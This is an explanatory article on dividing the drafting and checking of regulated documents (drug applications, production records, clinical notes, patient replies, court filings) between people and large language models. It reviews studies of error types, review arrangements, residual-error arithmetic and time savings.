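# Human-AI collaboration for creating and validating content in safety-critical regulated work

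## What is this work, and what counts as an error?

Human-AI collaboration in regulated writing means dividing the drafting and checking of official documents between people and large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, and it can write new text from instructions and source material. Drug companies use LLMs to draft applications and factory procedures, hospitals use them for notes and letters, and lawyers use them for court papers. A person or an official body still signs or clears the finished document and is responsible for it. The subject covers only documents in which an error can harm a patient or has legal consequences, which excludes most of what offices write with AI.

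### Five documents and their readers

A company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time in the United States must file an Investigational New Drug (IND) application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Part of the application summarises the nonclinical studies, which are done in animals and in test tubes. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of study reports at 50 to 70. The paper's two applications, both from the drug maker Takeda, drew on 18,870 and 11,425 pages. FDA reviewers read the summary to judge whether the trial is reasonably safe to begin. They look for figures such as the NOAEL (no observed adverse effect level), the highest dose at which the test animals showed no harm. Companies use the NOAEL to work out the first human dose, a step covered by FDA's guidance *Estimating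 the Maximum Safe Starting Dose in Initial Clinical Trials* (2005). One sentence that gives the wrong NOAEL for a study could cause healthy volunteers to receive too much of the drug.

In a drug factory, the equivalent document is the master production record, which is in effect the recipe. Operators work from it and inspectors read it afterwards. *Batch production and control records*, a federal rule in the eCFR (the US government's online text of its regulations), requires the paperwork for every batch to include an accurate reproduction of the master. A wrong weight in the master therefore passes into each batch until somebody notices.

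A discharge summary tells people who weren't there, such as the family doctor, the pharmacist and the next hospital, what happened during a hospital stay and what should happen now. If it leaves out that the hospital halved the dose of a blood thinner, the family doctor may well renew the old prescription. Most errors do much less damage than that. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a study of 100 emergency visits, found that LLM summaries were liable to invent and to leave out clinically relevant information, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average.

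Patients also write to their doctors through online portals to ask questions, request refills and follow up on test results. Nearly 90% of US health systems now offer these portals, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (2025). Health systems have begun to let models draft the replies because of the volume of messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors at a single rural health system. The person reading a reply is usually a layperson at home who cannot check it, so an error about whether to keep taking a tablet directly affects what they do next.

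The last kind is the court filing, which a judge and the opposing lawyers read. A wrong sentence may misstate a deadline or rest an argument on a case that does not exist. Filings have repeatedly cited cases that models fabricated. The client can lose the argument, and the lawyer can face a penalty.

### How a model drafts from sources

Models draft text such as a toxicology section from source material they are given rather than from memory. In the Takeda work, software extracted the text of the study reports from PDF files and sorted it by section of the application. It then inserted the text into prompts, the written instructions a model receives, which the team had fitted to Takeda's house style. A regulatory writer and an engineer had adjusted those prompts using five reports from each application, which they excluded from the later assessment. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the draft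 from the contents of the prompts.

*For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians produce notes with AI. A microphone captures the consultation, speech recognition turns it into a transcript, an LLM turns the transcript into a draft note, the clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text enters the patient's record. Each step can introduce new errors. A reviewer who compares the note only with the transcript will miss any speech recognition errors.

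A model can write something false even when it has been given the right source, because it chooses words that are probable given the source, its instructions and its training. Nothing in that process checks a finished sentence against the source unless someone builds a separate check. When the source lacks a piece of information, a sentence typical of similar documents is still probable, so the model may write it anyway. Toxicology summaries usually state a NOAEL, which is probably why the Takeda drafts gave NOAELs for studies on cells and tissues, where the concept does not apply. Readers can't identify these errors from the wording, because the same process produces true and false sentences that are equally polished. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) describes LLM output in medicine as often indistinguishable from what experts write.

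Better instructions can reduce errors in AI-drafted notes, but a sensible-looking change to the process can also make the drafts worse. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations, 25 with each of 18 set-ups. One prompt instructed the model in capital letters not to add anything that was not in the transcript, and warned that every decision was "life or death". Doctors still found nine unsupported sentences in those 25 notes, four of them serious. A reworked prompt, with more exact style rules and a way to mark missing information as unknown, left only one serious unsupported sentence. Having the model first list the facts and then write the note from its list, which sounds like an obvious safeguard, produced 25 serious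 ones. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these counts should not be taken as current rates.

### Who does what, and what regulation adds

All of this work involves three roles. The drafter, a person or a model, produces the first version. The reviewer, also a person or a model, compares the draft with its sources and the rules, and corrects or flags errors. The approver is the person or body whose signature or clearance allows the document to be used, and who is accountable for it. One person can hold two roles. For example, a doctor who corrects an AI-drafted note and then signs it is both reviewer and approver, so no second person checks the note before it takes effect.

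Reviewers do two jobs that people don't distinguish in everyday speech. Verification means checking whether a document matches its sources and its specification, such as whether the dose in the summary is the dose in the study report. Validation means checking whether the document, or a process, is fit for its intended use. Suppose a summary reports every figure correctly but doesn't mention liver damage in the animals until page 40, after a long account of how the laboratory mixed its solutions. It passes verification but fails validation, because an FDA reviewer might miss what matters for the safety of the trial.

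This work differs from ordinary professional writing first because someone other than the author decides what the document must contain. eCFR's *Master production and control records* lists, among other items, the weight or measure of every component, the theoretical yield with the limits beyond which the manufacturer must investigate, a copy of each label and the complete manufacturing instructions. A record that lacks one of these is defective even if every sentence in it is true. For IND applications, under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), sponsors (the companies or researchers behind a trial) are expected to follow a set format routinely but to use "considerable discretion" about what goes into each section, since that depends on the drug. A reviewer can therefore check a master record against a list, but has to judge whether an IND summary includes enough under each heading.

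The rules also require documentation of who did what. One person must prepare and date the master record and sign it with a full handwritten signature, and a second person must independently check, date and sign it. The wording implies that the first signatory prepared the text. If a model wrote the text and the first signatory only read it, the two signatures may show only that two people read it.

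Finally, this work has a named approver. In drug manufacturing, this is the quality unit. CustomsMobile's *Responsibilities of quality control unit* reproduces the federal rule that gives the unit authority to approve or reject materials, labelling and finished products and to review production records for errors. According to FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations*, an IND sponsor must identify the people who evaluated the study results and concluded that the trial was reasonably safe to begin, and give their qualifications.

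### Five kinds of error

People made all of the following errors long before AI models did. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that a clinical note written by a person contains, on average, at least one error and four omissions. The questions for AI-assisted work are which kinds of error occur, how serious they are and whether a reviewer can notice them.

A fabrication is a statement that no source supports; much of the literature calls it a hallucination. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026), from a group of hospitals in Taiwan, describes a model that sometimes produced an average body temperature that was nowhere in the record when it was used to extract patients' vital signs. The developers forbade it to introduce new values and required nurses to confirm every note, but decided that the remaining risk was still unacceptable. The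 system now displays the recorded vital signs directly, without using the model.

An omission is missing content that the reader needs or the rules require. Every relevant summary in the Takeda drafts lacked the dose-formulation analysis, the laboratory test of whether the animals' doses contained the stated amount of drug. Good laboratory practice, the quality standard for safety studies, requires this analysis.

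Wrong numbers are the easiest errors to describe. O'Kane and colleagues report that one speech recognition system transcribed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day as an instruction to wear it for a minimum of ten minutes. The resulting sentence is grammatical, and a tired reader could miss the error.

A misinterpretation occurs when the model has the source but reads it wrongly. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reports an example from a trial of LLM advice for African primary care. A clinician had written "FGC", for fair general condition, and the model expanded it to "female genital circumcision". The Takeda drafts contained a less obvious misinterpretation, stating that an effect grew with the dose in studies where it did not.

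A draft can emphasize the wrong things even when every sentence in it is true, so a checker that looks only for false statements will miss this kind of error. In the Takeda drafts, long descriptions of experimental methods took space from the findings, and the phrase "at higher doses" appeared where a number was needed. The expert who scored the drafts gave every section more than 89% for correctness, but gave the toxicology section of one application 6.7% for emphasis.

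Any of the five can be a critical error, one that could change a clinical, regulatory or legal decision. Asgari and colleagues used a similar definition for medical notes, calling an error "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Such definitions can be hard to apply. Eser and colleagues named two examples of a critical regulatory error in advance, an incorrectly attributed NOAEL and a missing dose-formulation analysis. Their drafts then assigned NOAELs to cell studies and left out the dose-formulation analysis every time, yet the paper reports no critical errors. Perhaps the single assessor judged that these instances would not have misled the FDA, but a stricter assessor could have counted quite a few critical errors under the same definition.

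"Hallucination" is an even looser term. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%), but only 82 of these, about 0.6% of all sentences, were fabrications in the sense used above. The rest reversed a statement's meaning, misplaced its context or asserted a cause nobody had mentioned. The African trial also counted anything "clinically inaccurate" as a hallucination. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026), a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and some of that spread must come from differences in what each team counted.

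### Why omissions are harder to see

A reviewer can see a false statement on the page, doubt it and look it up. Omissions are harder to catch, which O'Kane and colleagues attribute to the reviewer having to recognise what is absent. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that advises drug makers, makes the same point about factory documents.

The Asgari study illustrates how much more work it takes to find omissions than unsupported statements. To find unsupported statements, the doctors checked each of the 12,999 sentences in the notes against the transcripts. To find omissions, they had to judge whether each of 49,590 transcript sentences, nearly four times as many, was clinically relevant and, if so, check whether the note contained it. For an IND summary, looking for omissions would mean going back through thousands of pages of study reports.

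Even that would not find every omission, because the sources can have gaps too. If a manufacturer never ran a test that the law requires, comparing the draft with its sources will not reveal the omission. Only a reviewer who already knows the requirement can find it. The drug maker Purolea, which received a warning letter from the FDA in 2026, apparently had no such reviewer.

Omissions can be as big a problem as hallucinations even though each one is less often serious. In the same 450 notes, the doctors rated 44% of hallucinations as major and only 16.7% of omissions. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are the more likely source of harm, which is right per error. But omissions were far more common, so the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A reviewer who caught every false statement would have left more than three quarters of the major errors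 in place.

Even a reviewer with enough knowledge and time can miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026) note in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* that this bias is a particular concern where verification is complex. It can affect experts as well as novices. For example, a toxicologist who knows that a cell study has no NOAEL, and would delete one from a junior colleague's draft, may still accept one in a polished draft from a model.

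## Who writes first, and who checks?

An organisation that uses a model for this work has to decide who writes the first version and who checks it. Most of the options are variations on five arrangements, which differ in how much expert time they take and in what the reviewer has read before forming a judgement.

### Five ways to divide the work

The most obvious arrangement is for the model to draft and a person to check. Somebody gathers the sources, the model writes a complete draft from them, and the reviewer compares the draft with the sources, corrects it and passes it to the approver. Clinics that use AI for consultation notes work this way. The arrangement is attractive because checking usually takes less time than writing, but the reviewer must still know the subject well enough to have written the document. The reviewer reads the model's version before deciding what the document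 should contain, so they may never think of a finding that the model left out. Errors can come from the sources, the model and the reviewer's corrections.

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* shows that having an LLM write the first draft can change the mix of errors in the checked text. Residents (doctors in training) edited pairs of hospital-stay summaries, one written by a physician and one by an LLM, to a common standard. They made over 20% fewer edits to the LLM's versions, and senior physicians judged the edited pairs equal in overall quality. The edited LLM versions were more complete, but the residents had left somewhat more confabulations (roughly, fabrications) in them, most of them minor.

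A person can also write the draft and have a model check it. The expert works from the sources as before, then gives the model the finished draft, the sources and the rules, and asks for a list of suspected errors. Because the expert wrote the text, they already have a view of what it should contain when they read the model's comments. The remaining errors are mostly the expert's own slips that the model missed, plus any correct sentences the expert changed because of a false alarm. This saves no writing time and adds time to review the comments, so the benefit has to come from better documents. That seems achievable. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a randomised trial in which clinical officers with LLM support wrote more comprehensive notes than those without it.

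Alternatively, the expert and the model each work from the sources without seeing the other's version, and someone reconciles the two. For every difference, that person checks the source to see which version is right. This is better than pushing for agreement. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, a test of medical opinions from groups of models, warn that pressure to reach consensus can suppress a correct minority view. The comparison shows only differences, so it misses any error that both versions share. This arrangement also takes the most work, because it needs a full expert draft as well as the comparison. Two prose drafts differ in almost every sentence, so the method suits content with entries that can be lined up, such as a table of NOAELs or the component weights in a master production record.

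Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, tested a version of this in four areas of medicine. A clinician and an AI system judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, the case went to another clinician. The first clinician never learned what the AI had concluded. This arrangement was the most accurate for MRI scans (87%), X-rays (89%) and endoscopy (85%), while showing clinicians the AI's advice from the start worked best only for heart tracings (82%). The more usual set-ups had no extra clinician, which probably explains some of the gain.

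The expert and the model can also take turns writing. A medical writer might outline a section, have the model expand the outline, rewrite two paragraphs and then ask the model to shorten the result. The writer needs to know both the subject and how to instruct the model. Every turn can introduce an error, even in text the writer has already checked, because the model may change a dose when asked to shorten a paragraph. Somebody therefore has to compare the entire final version with the sources, preferably somebody who did not help write it, since the writer judges the text as it grows and never sees it fresh.

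There is some evidence that people do better work this way than when they only approve. O'Kane and colleagues report that approval rates for clinical notes were highest when clinicians drafted them together with AI. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2024) had 285 students write 1,000-word stories with ChatGPT 3.5. Students who could only confirm or reject its text took about as long as students who worked with it throughout, but their stories improved less over the ones they had written without AI. The difference was 0.43 points on a seven-point quality scale. Students who planned the story themselves and left the drafting to ChatGPT did about as well as those who worked with it throughout. Stories have no sources to contradict, so the experiment provides no evidence about factual errors. But it suggests that an expert should settle the structure and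 emphasis before the model writes, and emphasis was the weakest aspect of the Takeda drafts.

Finally, one model can draft and another can check, while a person reviews only a sample of the documents or those the checking model flags. The reviewer sees these drafts with the checking model's assessment and does not see the rest. If both models miss an error in an unflagged document, the error reaches the approver without any expert having read the document. This arrangement takes the least expert time per document, but it needs people who can design a sample and decide how readily the checking model should flag documents. It also cannot be used where a rule requires a person to check every document, as the federal rule on master production records does.

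The nearest example here comes from research rather than regulated writing. *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles* combined an LLM's labels with manual validation to identify reports of cancer trials. This cut the number of articles people had to label by about 80%, and the results scored 0.96 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong inclusions and missed articles. However, sorting articles into two groups is much easier to check than writing a toxicology summary.

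### How many errors are left?

We can compare these arrangements with some simple arithmetic. Let E be the number of errors in the draft, d the detection rate (the share of those errors that the reviewer finds and corrects) and F the number of new errors that the reviewer introduces, for example by "correcting" a figure that was right. Then:

residual errors = E(1 − d) + F

If a draft has 20 errors and a reviewer finds 60% of them and adds none, eight remain. If a second reviewer also finds 60%, independently of the first, 3.2 remain on average. The 60% is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic, and an organisation would have to measure its own rate.

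Readers are rarely that independent. The errors left after one check tend to be the hard ones, and two toxicologists with the same training may make the same assumptions. If the second reader cannot see half of the eight remaining errors, those four stay in the document. The reader finds 60% of the other four, leaving 5.6 errors in total. The second check removes 2.4 errors instead of 4.8, although the second reader is just as skilled and careful. More readers with the same blind spot would never bring the total below four. In general, if both readers have detection rate d and the second cannot see a share s of the errors the first missed, the residual is E(1 − d)(1 − (1 − s)d), again with F at zero.

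Shared blind spots are a particular concern when one model checks another. If the software that extracted the text of a study report dropped a table, neither model has access to the table's contents. A person who opens the original PDF can read the table, and so could add more to the check than a second model, even one that catches far more of the errors visible to both.

The same formula shows when a better drafter with a less attentive reviewer beats a process without AI. Call the errors in the human draft E₁ and the detection rate of its reviewer d₁, and use E₂ and d₂ for the model's draft and its reviewer. Leaving F aside, the process with the model produces fewer residual errors when:

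E₂ / E₁ < (1 − d₁) / (1 − d₂)

If a human draft contains 20 errors and a reviewer finds 60% of them, eight remain. Suppose reviewers relax when they read the model's polished text and find only 40%. The model's draft must then contain fewer than 13.3 errors, two thirds as many as the human draft, for the final document to improve. A draft with 12 errors leaves 7.2, which is an improvement. A draft with 15 leaves nine, so the final document is worse even though the model's draft had a quarter fewer errors than the human one. If reviewers find only 20%, the model's draft must contain fewer than ten errors, and if they sign without reading it, fewer than eight.

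The result also depends on what the organisation did before. Many doctors write and sign notes that no second person checks, so if a note contains 20 errors, all 20 stay. A model could produce a draft with 30 errors and the final note would still have fewer, because a doctor who found 40% of them would leave 18. The same model could reduce errors in a clinic but increase them at a drug company that already has every document reviewed.

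People often forget F, the number of errors the reviewer adds. Checking reduces errors only if the reviewer removes more than they add (E × d > F), which is easy with a bad draft and gets harder as drafts improve. If a draft has two errors and the reviewer fixes one but introduces two, the document ends up with three.

Reviewers also find some types of error more reliably than others. Suppose a draft contains five fabrications and 15 omissions, and a reviewer finds 80% of the fabrications but only 20% of the omissions. One fabrication and 12 omissions remain. If developers improve the model so that it makes four fewer fabrications, the final document will have 0.8 fewer errors on average. If it makes four fewer omissions instead, the document will have 3.2 fewer. It therefore makes sense to first reduce the types of error that reviewers often miss. It also makes sense to do this calculation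 separately for critical errors, because a total that includes minor errors such as misplaced commas can obscure a serious one such as a wrong dose.

General quality ratings do not provide these numbers, because a document can score well for organisation and thoroughness even when E is high. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden*, a review of studies, reports that AI-generated clinical documents were at least comparable in quality to those written by clinicians, but could still contain errors that clinicians need to correct.

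### Does it matter who goes first?

Researchers have tested the order of work directly, though for diagnosis and not for documents. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US doctors, almost all internal medicine specialists, each spent a one-hour session working through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomised the sessions between two set-ups. In one, 27 doctors saw the analysis of a customised GPT-4 before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors first answered using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the model the case and their answers, read its response and decided whether to revise. In both, the model could also summarise where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. Two doctors who did not know where the answers came from graded them on a 19-point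 scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

Doctors scored 85% on average when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so it could have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9% better, which was statistically significant. Doctors took slightly less time per case when the AI went first (631 seconds against 688), but this difference could also have been due to chance.

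Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. That baseline came from the first answers of the doctors who later consulted the AI, so their improvement from 75% to 82% includes whatever they would have gained from looking at the case again. Everett and colleagues credit the customised set-up for the gains, because an earlier trial with the same cases found no significant benefit from an ordinary LLM. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the new one, so experience may explain part of the difference.

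The model did at least as well by itself. The paper gives its score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results, with a median of 89.5%. The difference from the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but only 30 of the model's answers were scored, too few to show that the two were equally good. These data provide no evidence that doctors using the model were more accurate than the model alone.

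The trial also gives a rough idea of F when a model acts as the second reader. After consulting the AI, doctors improved their final diagnosis and next steps in 52 of 146 cases and made them worse in 12, a ratio of about four to one.

The most useful finding for document work came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards. They had instructed the model to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. When those answers were in the prompt, however, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the model worked without seeing them. The sample was small, at 29 cases for each set-up, but the gap is very large. A model that is given an expert's draft is therefore not an independent reader, even when asked for an independent opinion, and in the arithmetic above it shares some of the expert's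 blind spots. An organisation that wants two independent versions should keep the expert's version out of the model's prompt.

The scores transfer less well. Each case in the trial was a short, complete description that a doctor could form a view of in minutes. A toxicologist would have to read thousands of pages and write most of an IND summary to form an equally independent view of it. A score of 85% on a diagnostic exam also has no clear counterpart in a factory recipe, where one wrong weight can spoil every batch. There is little research to use in place of such trials. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, by Strong, Rogers and colleagues, reviewed 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that they concentrated on interpreting diagnostic tests, with fewer on administrative work.

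### Writing and deciding

An older finding seems more encouraging for document work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse when people chose between fixed options (g = −0.27) and better when they created open-ended content such as text or images (g = 0.19). The gain for creation was based on just 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

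Drafting regulated content is a creation task, but checking it is partly a decision task. The reviewer accepts, corrects or flags each statement in the draft, and the approver then signs or refuses to sign. They make these choices after seeing the model's output, as people did in more than 95% of the human-AI systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied. Searching for omissions is more open-ended, because nobody gives the reviewer a list of options. We can therefore infer little from the positive result for creation about whether reviewers will catch the errors in a draft.

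The study also found that when people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the combination was 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. On birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the combination was 90% accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

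This is a reason to divide the work on a document by content. A model may well be more reliable than a tired expert at copying 400 laboratory values, while the expert is better at judging whether a liver finding matters. Giving each the part they do better is different from having the expert review everything. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain (g = 0.22) was far from statistically significant, so the idea is plausible but mostly untested.

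Later reviews have not overturned this picture. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) repeats the contrast between decisions and creation without adding data. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using LLMs with clinicians working alone. Across three studies, there was no overall time saving. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates stayed at about 26 to 36%, and clinicians with an LLM did not always do better than the LLM alone.

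The analysis *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, posted by the health information forum HIFA, covered 52 clinical studies and found larger benefits when clinicians saw the AI's output alongside the case than when they judged the case first. This fits Everett's result for the final diagnosis and next steps. But it does not mean document reviewers should always read the model's version first. If an AI is right most of the time, showing its answer early will raise average accuracy even if people also accept more of its mistakes. In a regulated document, those mistakes are the errors that remain after review, and average accuracy can hide them.

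The study closest to document work is *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), in which 250 physicians wrote 2,250 treatment plans. Each plan was scored from 0 to 100 on how fully it met requirements that an expert panel had set for the case. Physicians averaged 53.4 unaided, 61.1 with a reference tool and 66.3 with an AI system. The AI's own plans, written in the same format, were shorter and scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it had helped. Some of the authors work for the company that developed the system, and a score based on meeting requirements favours a system built to cover them. Even so, the gap suggests that physicians left out much relevant material that the model could supply. A reviewer who cut such material from a regulated document would be adding omissions, which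 count towards F.

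## How good are AI drafts, and how much work do they save?

The largest published time savings from AI drafting are for first drafts, which are not yet ready to sign. The savings shrink, and sometimes disappear, when researchers also count the time people spend reading and correcting those drafts. Similarly, most studies of quality score the model's draft rather than the approved document.

### The 97% saving in drug applications

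Eser and colleagues report that AutoIND, a drafting tool from the software company Weave, cut the time needed to draft nonclinical summaries for IND applications by roughly 97%. They tested it on two past Takeda applications, which the FDA had already cleared in their human-written form. AutoIND took 3.7 hours to draft from 61 source reports for one application and 2.6 hours from 58 for the other, compared with about 100 hours of manual work for each.

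The 100 hours is an estimate by experienced regulatory writers at Takeda of how long such work takes, because the paper has no recorded times for the original summaries. The figure is the same for both applications, although one had 65% more source pages than the other. The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for the difference, but this means little when only two times were measured and they are compared with an estimate. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the result for first drafts. Even if the writers had needed only 40 hours, the tool would have cut drafting time by more than 90%.

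The recorded hours cover uploading the PDFs, extracting their text and generating the drafts, but apparently not adjusting the prompts beforehand. The paper also reports that output rose about 60-fold, from 0.2 to 12.1 pages an hour, while the time fell only about 30-fold. Longer drafts presumably account for the difference. AutoIND wrote three to five times as many words as an expert would, so much of the extra output was text that somebody would have to cut.

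The bigger problem is that the measured time savings leave out revision. Eser and colleagues found that 70–80% of cases needed cutting and 60–70% needed reordering, but they did not measure how long either job takes. They expect AI drafts to keep their advantage through several rounds of revision. Nobody has timed this, but they may well be right, since the AI draft of the first application would have to take 96 hours longer to revise than a human one to cancel the saving.

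An invented example shows why drafting time, total time and quality at approval are different measures. Suppose a writer takes 100 hours to draft a summary, and colleagues take another 50 to revise and check it. A model drafts the same summary in four hours, but revising and checking now take 100. Drafting time has fallen by 96%, but total time has fallen by only 31%, from 150 hours to 104. Suppose also that the human draft contained 20 errors and the model's draft 30, and that reviewers find 60% of the errors in either. The finished document then contains 12 errors instead of eight, so the company has saved 46 hours but made the document worse. It could spend another 30 hours on a second check that finds 40% of the remaining errors. That would leave 7.2 errors, slightly fewer than in the human-drafted version, but the saving in total time would drop to 16 hours, or 11%, even though a vendor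 could still truthfully advertise a 96% cut in drafting time.

### How good is an unedited draft?

A regulatory writer with at least six years' experience scored the Takeda drafts for correctness, completeness, conciseness, consistency, clarity, redundancy and emphasis. The writer marked several sub-criteria for each from 0 (not present) to 3 (fully compliant with what regulators expect), and the paper converts the points into percentages. One application scored 69.6% overall and the other 77.9%. Correctness was high throughout, but the toxicology sections, where an FDA reviewer looks for reasons to stop a trial, scored much lower on completeness (32% and 59%) and lowest on emphasis (6.7% and 37%).

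The scores don't support Eser and colleagues' conclusion that 10 to 25% of the content needed revision. The drafts fell 22 to 30 percentage points short of full marks, and points lost don't measure how much of the text needs revision. A draft that puts its results before its methods might lose only a few points for clarity and still need most of its paragraphs moved. The paper also gives no score for a human first draft, so we can't tell whether one would score above or below 70%.

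The claim that the drafts contained no critical errors is weak because, as noted earlier, they contained both of the paper's examples of critical errors. The experts who reviewed the drafts thought that no single error would necessarily have prevented the application from being accepted. But according to the paper, the omissions made the documents unsuitable for submission, and 35% of the summaries lacked essential parts of the study design, such as the number of animals in each group. Takeda and Weave paid for the study, and Weave employees, who own shares in the company, helped write the paper. To their credit, they published many findings that are unflattering to the product.

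Discharge reports allow a fairer comparison, because the same people scored both the AI's and the doctors' versions. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 consecutive cases from nine departments of a Spanish hospital. GPT-4.1 wrote a report for each case from the records the doctor had at discharge. Ten family doctors from outside the hospital each read both reports for 12 patients, rating them from 1 to 10 overall and from 1 to 3 on 13 parts. The paper calls the AI versions "AI-assisted", but nobody had edited them.

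The AI reports averaged 8.14 and the doctors' reports 7.30. Only 3.3% of the AI reports scored five or less, compared with 9.9% of the doctors'. The AI did better on nine of the 13 parts, though three of those differences lost statistical significance after correction for the 13 comparisons. The largest gains were in family history (1.88 against 1.28) and the main diagnosis (2.85 against 2.44). Some of the gap comes from faults that could be fixed without an LLM. The raters complained most often about unexplained acronyms in the doctors' reports, and they also objected to typing errors and to reports that mixed Catalan with Spanish.

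The doctors scored higher on allergies (2.69 against 2.46). The model tended to use a stock phrase that left it unclear whether anyone had checked that the patient had no allergies. A family doctor might prescribe an antibiotic because of that phrase, so this lower score could matter more than all the gains in family history. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues want hospitals to take allergies from verified fields in the record rather than let the model infer them.

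Several facts cast doubt on the size of the AI's lead. The raters knew which report was which, only one of them scored each case, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company that built the tool. Three of the ten raters gave the doctors' reports higher scores on average. The ratings also don't show how many statements in either report contradicted the patient's record. Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues cite a blinded comparison in which readers liked AI and physician summaries about equally, although the AI's were less comprehensive and contained more errors. They cite another, from a Dutch hospital, in which the AI's summaries were less complete but did not differ significantly in total quality.

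For X-rays and other medical images, AI-written reports seem slightly worse than radiologists' reports. Huang and colleagues reviewed 101 studies, and their clearest figures come from a chest X-ray study in which a specialised model wrote the reports unaided. Readers accepted the AI's reports in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologists' in 73.3%. They judged that the AI had missed a finding in 18.5% of ratings, compared with 17.8% for radiologists, and had reported one that wasn't there in 11.3%, compared with 9.7%. Each percentage is out of 8,580 ratings, but several readers rated the same reports, so the study had far fewer independent cases.

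Huang and colleagues rated none of the 101 studies as having a low risk of bias. They assessed how researchers had handled failed or unusable reports in 68 of the studies, and judged the risk of bias to be high in 66 and serious in the other two. Leaving out the cases in which a model produced nothing usable would make almost any model look better than it is, because the average would cover only the successes, while a hospital would also have to deal with the failures.

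Drafts that are good on average can also include a few dangerous ones. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Physicians reported working more efficiently with the drafts, but about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

### How much editing do drafts need?

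Even a good draft may not contain what the person signing it wants to say. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), a Dartmouth study of patient messages, tries to measure this. The researchers had 146,000 conversations, but they set aside about 144,000 as training material and tested the drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. News coverage gave the impression that they had evaluated drafts for all 146,000.

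Each test message had a reply written by a real clinician, which a separate model compared with the AI's draft. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as something the clinician would have to add, and content found only in the draft counted as something to delete. Recall is the percentage of the clinician's reply that the draft already contained, and precision is the percentage of the draft that the clinician would keep. The researchers interpret the harmonic mean of the two, the F1 score, as the share of editing work that the draft saves.

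Gemini 2.5 Pro did best among the commercial models. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians had written, but the clinicians would have deleted 80% of each draft. It scored 0.26, which the researchers take to mean about a quarter less editing. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3-8B both scored 0.25. Qwen3-8B is a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on examples of better and worse replies, and a hospital could run it on its own computers.

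One clinician's reply, used as the draft for another clinician, scored 0.24, no better than the models' score of about a quarter. Clinicians disagree about what to write, so a model that isn't told whose reply it is drafting can't be expected to score very high. The need for heavy editing is therefore a weaker criticism of the models than it first appears.

The estimate could also be wrong in either direction, because no clinician edited anything. A busy doctor may accept a reply that differs from the one they would have written, which would mean less editing than the score implies but would also leave more of the model's judgements in the reply. The score also gives additions and deletions equal weight, although deleting a sentence takes much less time than writing one.

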